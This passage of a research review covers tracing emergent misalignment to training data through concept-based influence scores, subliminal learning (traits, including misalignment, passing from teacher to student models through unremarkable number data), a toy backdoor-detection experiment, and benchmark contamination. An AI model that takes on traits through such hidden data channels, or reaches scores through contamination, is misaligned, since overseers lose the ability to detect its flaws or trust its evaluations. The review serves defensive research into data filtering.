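The method still needs a test text. Kowal and colleagues took replies from the fine-tuned model, had a language model rate how evil each was, and averaged the gradients over the highest-rated ones. The wording of those replies can still affect the score, because it affects how a(x_test) changes with the parameters.

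Concept Influence might also reduce surface bias by excluding the model's top layers from the score. The vectors came from layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Parameters above the chosen layer can't affect f_v, so they drop out of the score. In Anthropic's experiments, the top layers were among the most sensitive to detailed wording. Restricting an ordinary influence function to the same layers would test this explanation, but Kowal and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

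### Projection Difference and Vector Filter

Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper scores from the formula. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's activations. Let J_test and J_train be matrices that describe how the activations on each text change with the parameters. By the chain rule,

∇f_v(x_test) = J_testᵀ v and ∇L(z) = J_trainᵀ g.

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix removes all information about curvature and gives

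−vᵀ M g, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ.

M describes how a parameter change that alters the activations on the training text affects the activations on the test text. Replacing M with the identity as well leaves −v · g, which no longer depends on the test text or accounts for how training on one text affects the model's behaviour on another.

The vector −g is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training reply more likely. The next step replaces it with something easier to compute. If y is the training reply to a prompt x, and y′ is the reply the model would give by itself, then

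Projection Difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

Chen and colleagues had already proposed this score for screening training data. The difference between the two sets of activations would be an exact substitute for the gradient if training minimised half the squared distance between them. Real training minimises a loss on tokens, so the substitute is only rough.

Leaving out the model's own reply gives the cheapest score:

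Vector Filter = v · a(x, y).

Vector Filter scores only the training reply, so it doesn't show whether training on that reply would change the model's behaviour. Suppose a training reply scores 3 along the evil direction and the model's own reply to the same prompt scores 2.9, while for another prompt the scores are 2 and 0. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, although the model already behaves that way. Projection Difference subtracts the model's own score from the training reply's score, which gives 0.1 and 2, so it ranks the second example higher.

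Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples.

| Method | What it leaves out of Concept Influence | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence function | nothing, but the target is an answer | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | – | 1,170 s |
| Projection Difference | curvature, transfer between texts, the actual loss gradient | 142 s |
| Vector Filter | all of these and the model's own reply | 57 s |

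The times for the two gradient methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap in running time is larger. Kowal and colleagues call the faster scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but the derivation doesn't bound the error of any step. Testing whether the omitted parts matter requires retraining.

### Filtering and retraining

For the main experiments, Kowal and colleagues used four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. Half the replies in each dataset were bad and half were sound. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and trained again. A language model then scored the new model's replies for the trait from 0 to 100.

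With Qwen and the evil trait, Concept Influence performed best on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-ranked examples could also be more harmful than training on the whole dataset. The full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while the 10–20% of examples with the highest influence gave a score of around 10.

Vector Filter and Projection Difference, which need less compute, beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the bad replies look malicious. They did much worse on the maths mistakes. Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than the influence-based methods. One mistaken solution says that Natalia, who sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, sold 96 in May. The activations on such a reply probably contain little that resembles malice. If training on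 it still makes the model malicious, it does so through changes to the parameters, which these two methods don't take into account.

Concept Influence wasn't always the best method. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference did better on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own reply helped because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic. For Llama, the vector-based methods outperformed ordinary influence functions on both traits, and Vector Filter worked well. Insecure code did not misalign Llama, so that dataset could not test how well the methods trace misalignment in that model.

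Changing the target changed the ranking a lot. On three of the four datasets, the correlation between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions was only 0.37–0.45, even though the two formulas differ only in f. Concept Influence generally agreed better with the two low-compute methods that use the same vector.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OASST1, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, though the difference was within the margin of error,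 and better when they kept more than 10%.

The simplest method thus gave the best result on the most realistic data. The toxic conversations in OASST1 are probably overt, which would suit a method that only detects signs of the trait. The improvement was only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

### Does Concept Influence reduce surface bias?

In their summary for FAR.AI, the research organisation where most of them work, Kowal and colleagues say that traditional attribution often finds data that looks like the query's output instead of data that causes the behaviour. They support this with earlier work, including the finding that BM25 rivals influence methods at fact tracing. But they don't measure lexical overlap between the test replies and the examples each method selects, either in the paper or in its appendices. The only direct comparison is one worked example.

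In the example, the misaligned Qwen model is asked about getting revenge and recommends buying a weapon on the black market. Its reply also mentions identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by SAE features and compared the most influential groups under each method. The labels for ordinary influence functions included "legal terms", "tax relief" and "culinary experiences", while those for Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories, criminality and criticism of society.

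The second list seems closer to malice. But the printed reply mentions neither tax nor food, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain all of the first list. The comparison also depends on the feature labels, which can be unreliable. Kowal and colleagues point out that the top group for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top group for influence functions. This ratio has no clear meaning, because one score predicts a change in an activation and the other predicts a change in the loss on an answer.

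A retraining experiment gives better evidence. Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups of examples, starting with the most influential, and found that removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence had more effect on the evil trait. This shows that those groups were more relevant to the trait on that dataset, but not that shared wording was the problem. Averaging over five test replies instead of using one also made little difference to the results. If the wording of individual replies were a major source of error, averaging should have helped somewhat.

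### When all the examples are harmful

Half the examples in Kowal and colleagues' datasets were sound, so a method could do well simply by recognising bad replies. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used datasets in which every reply was bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, which made 45% of its answers to a set of test questions misaligned. They then removed 20% of the examples, chosen in several ways, and retrained the model 12 times for each way of choosing.

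| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% most influential | about 40% |
| 20% least influential | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Influence predicted the effect of removal better than harmfulness did. The gap was larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on a small selection. Between 20% and 60% of answers were misaligned, depending on which 5% of the bad advice they used. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two with a score of 0.9998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EK-FAC scored 0.917, but filtering with it worked at least as well as filtering with WildGuard.

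These results are more favourable to influence functions than the deletion tests by Luo and colleagues, perhaps because Paulo and colleagues removed a much larger share of the data. But a model trained without the worst fifth of the bad advice still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. This kind of filtering shows that some examples matter more than others, but it would not make such a dataset safe.

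Paulo and colleagues also used a simpler method to reduce surface bias, one that requires no concept vector. They took ten answers to each of 44 questions and weighted each answer's gradient by how misaligned the answer was compared with the others to the same question. Whatever the answers to a question had in common, such as the subject, tended to cancel out.

It is still unclear why some bad advice is more influential than other bad advice. A language model rated the examples on properties such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential harm. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by these ratings had less effect than choosing them by influence. Influence rankings also varied between models. On the career and educational advice, two models' influence scores were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas two runs of the same model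 had a correlation of 0.75–0.85. A classifier that uses only the text can't capture this variation, because it gives an example the same score whichever model will train on it.

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, scored each token of bad medical advice by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. In Llama, medical terms were rare among the highest-scoring tokens, while words that express certainty or play down a risk, such as "completely", "safe" and "unnecessary", were common. They then trained new models on the same text but ignored the loss on the highest-scoring 40% of tokens. Misaligned answers fell from 8.6% to 0.4%, while ignoring a random 40% left the rate at 8.0%. A Qwen model gave a similar result.

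So the wording may matter more than the medical subject. But fine-tuning changes surprising tokens most, so ignoring the top tokens removed more of the training signal than ignoring random ones. The treated model was also much worse at predicting the bad advice, which means it had learned less overall. In Qwen, the prominence of confident words mostly disappeared after Masud and Parvez controlled for how surprising each token was. Each condition had only one training run.

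Training data can also resemble misaligned behaviour in subject matter without causing it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced the SAE features behind misaligned behaviour to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A filter based only on villainous content would have rated both sets as dangerous. The documents may still have shaped the features during pretraining, which the experiment did not test.

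A more basic limitation of persona vectors as filters is that someone has to choose the traits in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two kinds of training data that teach a model the same seven false facts. Only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two kinds for every fact. The paper notes that such a screen can't flag a problem that nobody anticipated. Kowal and colleagues had some success with an unsupervised approach in what they describe as a toy setting. They looked for features that appeared only after a very small model had learned a backdoor, then ranked the training data by influence on those features. The ranking found the backdoor examples with a precision-recall score of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

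### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader can see that the code is insecure or the advice is bad. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) describe what they call subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it. They told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only replies that consisted of numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

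Misalignment can also pass from a teacher model to a student through numbers. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o became misaligned after training on numbers from a copy prompted to be evil, but those numbers often included ones with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Cloud and colleagues banned 34 such numbers and used a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers.

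In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems. Cloud and colleagues discarded every solution with a wrong answer and every solution that GPT-4.1 rated as even slightly suspect, 56% of the total. The student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

Several findings make it unlikely that the filters missed some subtle reference to the trait. Showing the model the same examples in its prompt, without training on them, had no effect. Traits also did not pass reliably between models with different starting parameters, but they did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share theirs. A hidden reference to owls should have affected any model that could understand it.

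Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to explain the effect. With a squared loss, the main idea takes only a few lines. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same parameters and that training has moved the teacher's by a small amount Δ_T. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes a gradient step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, its parameters move by

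Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T, so Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and nearly always moves partly in the same direction, whatever the input is about. If the student and teacher start from different parameters, the difference in their outputs is no longer JΔ_T and the argument fails. The theorem covers one small step, while the experiments involve many steps on sampled and filtered text, so the theorem makes the effect plausible but does not predict its size.

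In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that much of the effect depends on one direction in the activations. A prompt such as "You love cats" acts roughly like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

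Blank and colleagues report that the gradients on the teacher's data have a small but consistent component along the vector. That component is essentially v · g, the quantity in the derivation of Projection Difference just before gradients are replaced with differences in activations. A screen based on v · g might therefore detect the trait across a whole dataset of numbers, if someone knew which trait to look for and used the right model, but nobody in these studies has tried it.

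Other results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on the size of the set of parameters that LoRA adds, and disappears when all parameters are trained. It also depends on the prompt. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. As with emergent misalignment, similarity of format helps determine when a trait appears. However, these results come from open models, and the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for GPT-4.1 doesn't disclose its method.

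### Filters that read content

Subliminal learning limits every filter that selects training data by its content, whether the filter uses keywords, embeddings, a language model or a human reader. Two equally meaningless lists of numbers can have different effects because different teacher models generated them, and the same list can affect one student model but not another. A better measure of meaning would not help in these cases, because causal relevance depends on the relation between the text, its source and the model that trains on it.

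Training text can even pass on a preference that its content contradicts. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrase ordinary text, and kept only faithful paraphrases. Student models of a dolphin-loving teacher became 19 percentage points more likely to choose dolphins when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and 18 points when it contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight further tasks, even after filtering the data with both fixed rules and GPT-4.1. It also introduces STIFLE, which identified and prevented the transfer without prior knowledge of the trait and without harming task performance.

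Gradient methods don't depend on meaning, so they might succeed where content filters fail. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* on three models with three animals each. They ranked the training data, trained separate students on the top and bottom tenths, and compared the gap between these students with the full effect of fine-tuning. When they ranked individual tokens with EK-FAC, the gap was between 0.25 and 1.3 times the full effect. When they ranked whole examples, it was indistinguishable from zero for three of the nine model-animal combinations. Comparing gradients by cosine similarity, which had worked nearly as well as EK-FAC on bad advice, had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

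A different method was usually better at the token level. It finds the tokens where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. But it requires several alternative teachers, which a developer who downloads a suspicious dataset is unlikely to have. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where training data and models come from. A developer who knows which model wrote the data can test that model directly for unwanted traits, or train a student from a different starting point.

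## Detecting benchmark contamination in Olmo 3's training data

If a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, the model may score well without being good at the kind of task the benchmark is meant to measure. Researchers call this contamination, and most developers try to prevent it by searching their data for test questions and removing the matches. Outsiders can rarely check what such a search misses, but they can for Olmo 3, a 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public.

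### Filters that match wording

For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for 13-grams that a test item shared with the training data. For GPT-4, it searched for shared strings of 50 characters. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked up the published methods for nine model releases and found mostly variations on these two, with n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic filter, and it gives no details.

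Changing two words can remove every 13-gram match from a 30-word question. If someone changes the 10th and 20th words, the longest unchanged run is ten words.

The Olmo team wrote its own tool, decon, which tolerates some edits. It takes n-grams from each training document at regular intervals and looks them up in an index of n-grams from the benchmarks. When one matches, the tool extends the match in both directions, and drops a benchmark item once 11 n-grams have failed to match it. It then computes

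overlap = (total IDF of the question's n-grams found in the document) / (total IDF of all the question's n-grams),

where IDF gives rare n-grams more weight, as in BM25. For an item with a question and an answer, the basic score is 0.75 times the question's overlap plus 0.25 times the answer's. Further adjustments make short texts harder to flag.

*Fast contamination detection for ML training data*, the documentation for a public copy of decon, lists 5-grams and a threshold of 0.8 among its settings. Spiesberger and colleagues list 13-grams for Olmo 3 itself. The 30-word question has 26 5-grams, and the two changed words leave 16 of them intact. If all 26 have the same IDF, the overlap is 0.62. Even with a perfect match on the answer, the score is 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the document would stay in the training data. With one changed word, the score would be 0.86 and the tool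 would flag the document.

The Olmo team also tested whether filtering affected the scores by running midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and fine-tuning, with and without the documents that decon had flagged. Some scores were substantially higher with the contaminated data, including those on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD, but others were not. Decon had found all of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but the model did better on GSM8K after the team removed it, perhaps because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. The filter also removed more than 60,000 examples from DROP's training split, so the fall in the DROP score may be partly due to the loss of those examples.

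### Rephrased test items

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reworded items from GSM8K, HumanEval (short Python tasks) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) without changing the problems, then trained models on the new versions. A 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level on the original tests.

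They also found that n-gram filters can produce false positives. Two unrelated multiple-choice questions may match because they offer the same options in the same order.

Yang and colleagues searched widely used training sets with their own detector and found previously unreported contamination. But their training experiments used deliberately rephrased test items and measured the effect only on those items. The experiments didn't show whether naturally occurring duplicates in training data matter, or whether a duplicate of one test item helps a model with the others.

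### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues studied both questions. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. This includes harder problems that contain the test problem as a special case.

The search covered about 260 gigabytes of text, including 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data and all of its post-training data (the examples used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). Computing the embeddings took two days on eight graphics processors. For each item in two programming benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash judged up to 100 candidates per dataset, drawn from the 0.1% of texts with the highest cosine similarity. Gemini 3 Pro then checked the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted.

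The judge was necessary because a high cosine didn't guarantee a duplicate. Duplicates made up 60–85% of the candidates with a cosine above 0.8 and less than 1% of those below about 0.35.

All the items in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. This is one of the MBPP pairs:

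| | Test item | Training text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Python | C or C++ |
| Function name | `volume_sphere` | `VolSphere` |
| Calculation | `(4/3) * math.pi * r * r * r` | `(4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3)` |

The two share almost no wording apart from the fraction. The training text is also wrong. In C, dividing the whole number 4 by the whole number 3 gives 1, so the function returns a volume a quarter too small. The judge still labelled the pair equivalent, which is reasonable for the task, but the label is little evidence of what a model would learn from the training text.

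Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs they labelled exact or equivalent. When the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds. This is plausible for the number of duplicates, but less so for the share of items with at least one duplicate, because one false match among 100 candidates is enough to count an item as duplicated. The first judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. If its errors were independent, about 99% of items would get at least one false match from 100 unrelated candidates. The second judge should have removed many of these false matches, but the measured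 error rates are for the first judge.

These errors hardly matter for MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates, far more than the errors could explain. The CodeForces figure is less certain, since the search confirmed only 1,150 pairs for 468 problems. The judge accepted none of 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of 1%. At that rate, 63% of the problems would have at least one false match among 100 candidates.

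Spiesberger and colleagues also had a language model sort all the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 1,200 of the confirmed MBPP pairs by type.

| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly word for word | 15% | 2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 10% | 19% |
| Another programming or human language | 2% | 9% |
| Complementary problem | 2% | 4% |
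| More general problem | 8% | 23% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63% | 43% |

The last row uses "duplicate" more broadly than usual. In one pair, the test item asks for the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string, and the training text asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The same well-known algorithm solves both, but many programmers would call the training text a lesson in that algorithm rather than a duplicate of the test item.

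### What the standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the confirmed pairs. The figures are the shares of pairs that each one removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4: 50-character match | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3: 13-grams | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.8% | 0.04% |
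| MinHash with 13-grams | 0.1% | 0% |
| All methods combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

No single method removed more than 6.5%. These figures don't measure how much contamination the filters catch overall. The Olmo team had removed many matches from the midtraining data before the search, so the remaining contamination was bound to be hard for a word-matching filter to catch.

Comparing meanings didn't always work better. A filter based on code embeddings, with a cosine threshold of 0.8, removed only 0.2% of the MBPP pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues did better by fine-tuning two small language models on the judge's labels. The MBPP version found 89% of the duplicates in a validation set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the other pairs. But real duplicates are rare. In 10,000 texts with four duplicates of a given item, a model with these error rates would flag about 70 texts wrongly and three or four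 correctly, so a developer would still need to narrow down the candidates first.

The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. A simple word match is enough to find such copies, and the team has since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the copies explain why the model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. But the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no copies, so the later gain may also have had other causes.

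### Fine-tuning on half a benchmark

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on the original items from both halves. If the model only memorizes answers, it should improve only on the half whose duplicates it was trained on. If it learns something more general, it should also improve on the other half, and perhaps on the control, a different benchmark from a similar field.

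The clearest results came from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories. The researchers used its 250 murder mysteries, each of which has two suspects and comes from a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity. They made semantic duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing one or more branches that didn't affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out the reasoning for each training example. Another run used texts from Olmo 3's own fine-tuning data that were close to the test items in embedding space but weren't duplicates.

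| Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New story, same facts | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| New story, several facts changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
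| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Reordered, renamed and paraphrased | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
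| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9% | not reported |

Training on any kind of duplicate raised MuSR accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Exact copies helped no more than duplicates that told a new story, and the model did no better on the mysteries it had trained on than on the others. Similar texts that weren't duplicates had almost no effect.

Spiesberger and colleagues take this last result as evidence that similarity in topic isn't enough. The MuSR run is a weak test of that, because the closest texts in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and included nothing like a MuSR puzzle. The MBPP run is a better test because the corpus contains many similar programming tasks. Training on those raised accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 7.2 for semantic duplicates on the untrained half. But each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the experiment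 can't reliably distinguish the two effects.

Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP items also improved performance beyond that benchmark, raising the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. Exact duplicates mostly helped with the items the model had trained on, which looks more like memorisation. One possible reason for the difference is that the semantic duplicates taught the model more about programming, because they contained new solutions with a comment above each line of code.

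Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates barely improved accuracy on ZebraLogic. In these puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out, for instance, who lives in which house and what colour it is. One version of the duplicates, which reordered the clues, replaced categories (colours with shapes, say) and paraphrased the text, lowered accuracy by almost 9 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and the reasoning too different in form from the test. Fine-tuning on similar texts lowered accuracy even more, by 14 points. Many of these texts were much easier puzzles, which may have taught the model to reason too briefly. The baseline is also unreliable, because the model had already trained on copies of about half the test.

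### Duplicates at an estimated natural rate

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in ordinary training, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are. For a given MBPP item, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, or about 4 in 10,000 texts.

They applied this rate to MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data they searched. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates of 125 mysteries, four for each mystery. Another run used four exact copies of each mystery instead. They trained three models for ten passes over the data and sampled 20 answers per question.

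| Model | Items tested | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | duplicated half | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | other half | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | duplicated half | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | other half | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | duplicated half | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100% |
| | other half | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

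Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points in all three models. All three differences were statistically significant, though only barely for Olmo 3 (p = 0.037). Olmo 3 showed no difference on the other half after five passes, and part of its final gap arose because the accuracy of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Olmo 3's own instruction fine-tuning used only two passes. By the fifth pass, the gain was already 5 points for Qwen3 and 13 for Qwen3.5.

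The rate is realistic only for a single item. Because half of MuSR had duplicates at once, they made up 5% of the training data. If each of the 257 items in MBPP's test set had separate duplicates at a rate of 4 in 10,000, the duplicates would fill about 10% of the corpus. That is implausible for a corpus made mostly of web pages, unless many texts count as duplicates of several items. A simple programming exercise might well duplicate several items, but a murder mystery with its own suspects and clues would not. The experiment therefore shows that a few duplicates per item can raise a score, but not how much MuSR-like material a typical training set contains.

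### Contamination or learning the task?

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation when it reaches unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. The evidence that the gain reaches unseen items is strong on MuSR, but the evidence that it doesn't reach related benchmarks is weak, as they acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the model could have become somewhat better at solving mysteries without any visible change in its score. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval was the most suitable control of the three, and the model's score on it rose.

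The equal gains on both halves of MuSR suggest that the model learned how to solve this kind of mystery. How much it improved also seems to depend on the quality of the reasoning it was shown. Accuracy after fine-tuning reached 86–87% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning and 81–83% when GPT-4.1 mini wrote it. Opus itself scored about 92% on MuSR, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 84%. This may also affect the comparison with similar texts, because if those texts kept their original answers, the two runs differed in the quality of the reasoning as well as in the problems.

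Developers often teach models a type of test on purpose. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute took 7,500 problems from the training split of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and generated 100 similar ones from each. A trial run with this data, mixed with an equal amount of web text, raised the MATH score by 13 points and the GSM8K score by 14. The data included no test items, so most people would call this training and not contamination, but it affected the score much as the MuSR duplicates affected the score on the untrained half.

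Whether such a gain is a problem depends on how people use the score. A company that needs a model to solve MuSR-style puzzles can rely on the higher score. But if the skill doesn't transfer, someone who treats the score as a measure of general reasoning will overestimate the model. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that "training on the test task" can distort comparisons between models even if none of them has seen the test.

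Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that developers no longer need models to generalise far from their training data, because they can include every common task in it. They reply that developers should then say so, and that covering many tasks may still not be the same as handling new ones. They also warn against reading their results as proof that progress in AI is an illusion.

The MuSR results mean that even a perfect semantic filter would not solve the problem if it compared texts with test items one at a time. The training data contained no duplicates of the items in the untrained half, so such a filter would have flagged nothing there, yet the score on those items rose by 20 points. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance, and replacing test items regularly. But new items from the same generator would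 not be enough, because a model that has learned the format would do well on those too.

### Soft search

Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, describe a search tool that falls between exact matching and embeddings of whole texts. It keeps the order of the words but lets each one differ slightly, and allows insertions and deletions. If cᵢ is the cosine similarity between the i-th word of the query and the i-th word of the match, then before any penalty for added or missing words

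similarity = 1 − log_β [1 + Σ (β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)],

with β set to 10,000. The result is slightly lower than the smallest cᵢ, so one badly matched word is enough to rule out a match. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62, because "gold" and "bronze" have a cosine of 0.63.

Yoneda and colleagues split each test question into overlapping strings of ten tokens. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its strings had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Exact matching had already flagged 338 of 2,564 items from seven benchmarks. This soft search added 36, and manual inspection confirmed 29 of them. In 18 of those, the text was almost the same, sometimes with only a comma added. The other 11 used the same template with different numbers. For example, one question in MATH gives the sum and difference of two numbers and asks for the larger.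 The corpus contained the same question with other numbers, followed by a solution.

The increase from 338 to 367 confirmed or exact matches is modest compared with the figures for CodeForces and MBPP. The studies use different benchmarks and corpora, and they also define a duplicate differently. Soft search works word by word and can't match "U.S." with "United States", let alone two different problems with the same algorithm. But it searches the whole corpus in under 0.3 seconds for most queries, and a person can check all its findings. Yoneda and colleagues didn't train a model with and without the matched texts, so the effect of the 29 additional matches on test scores is unknown.

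### Membership inference

The methods so far require access to the training data. Membership inference methods instead try to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Many look for text to which the model assigns an unusually high probability. To evaluate such a method, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and comparable ones that were not (non-members).

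*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that the members and non-members in common test sets could be told apart without consulting the model. In a fair comparison, a method with no access to the model should do no better than guessing. But in many sets, the members came from before a cutoff date and the non-members from after it. Because sources such as Wikipedia change over time, a classifier could succeed by recognising the date of a text. The makers of other sets had collected or processed the two groups in slightly different ways. Matching the groups on average style didn't always help, because unusual texts could still reveal which group they belonged to.

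A membership test could therefore appear to detect memorisation when it was responding to dates and style. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) reports that current methods are largely ineffective once these differences are gone. It also argues that the problem extends beyond particular test sets, because trusting a positive result requires knowing how often the method would flag the same kind of text if the model had never seen it. For an article already on the web, there is usually no suitable set of unseen articles from which to estimate this, so better detection methods would have the same problem.

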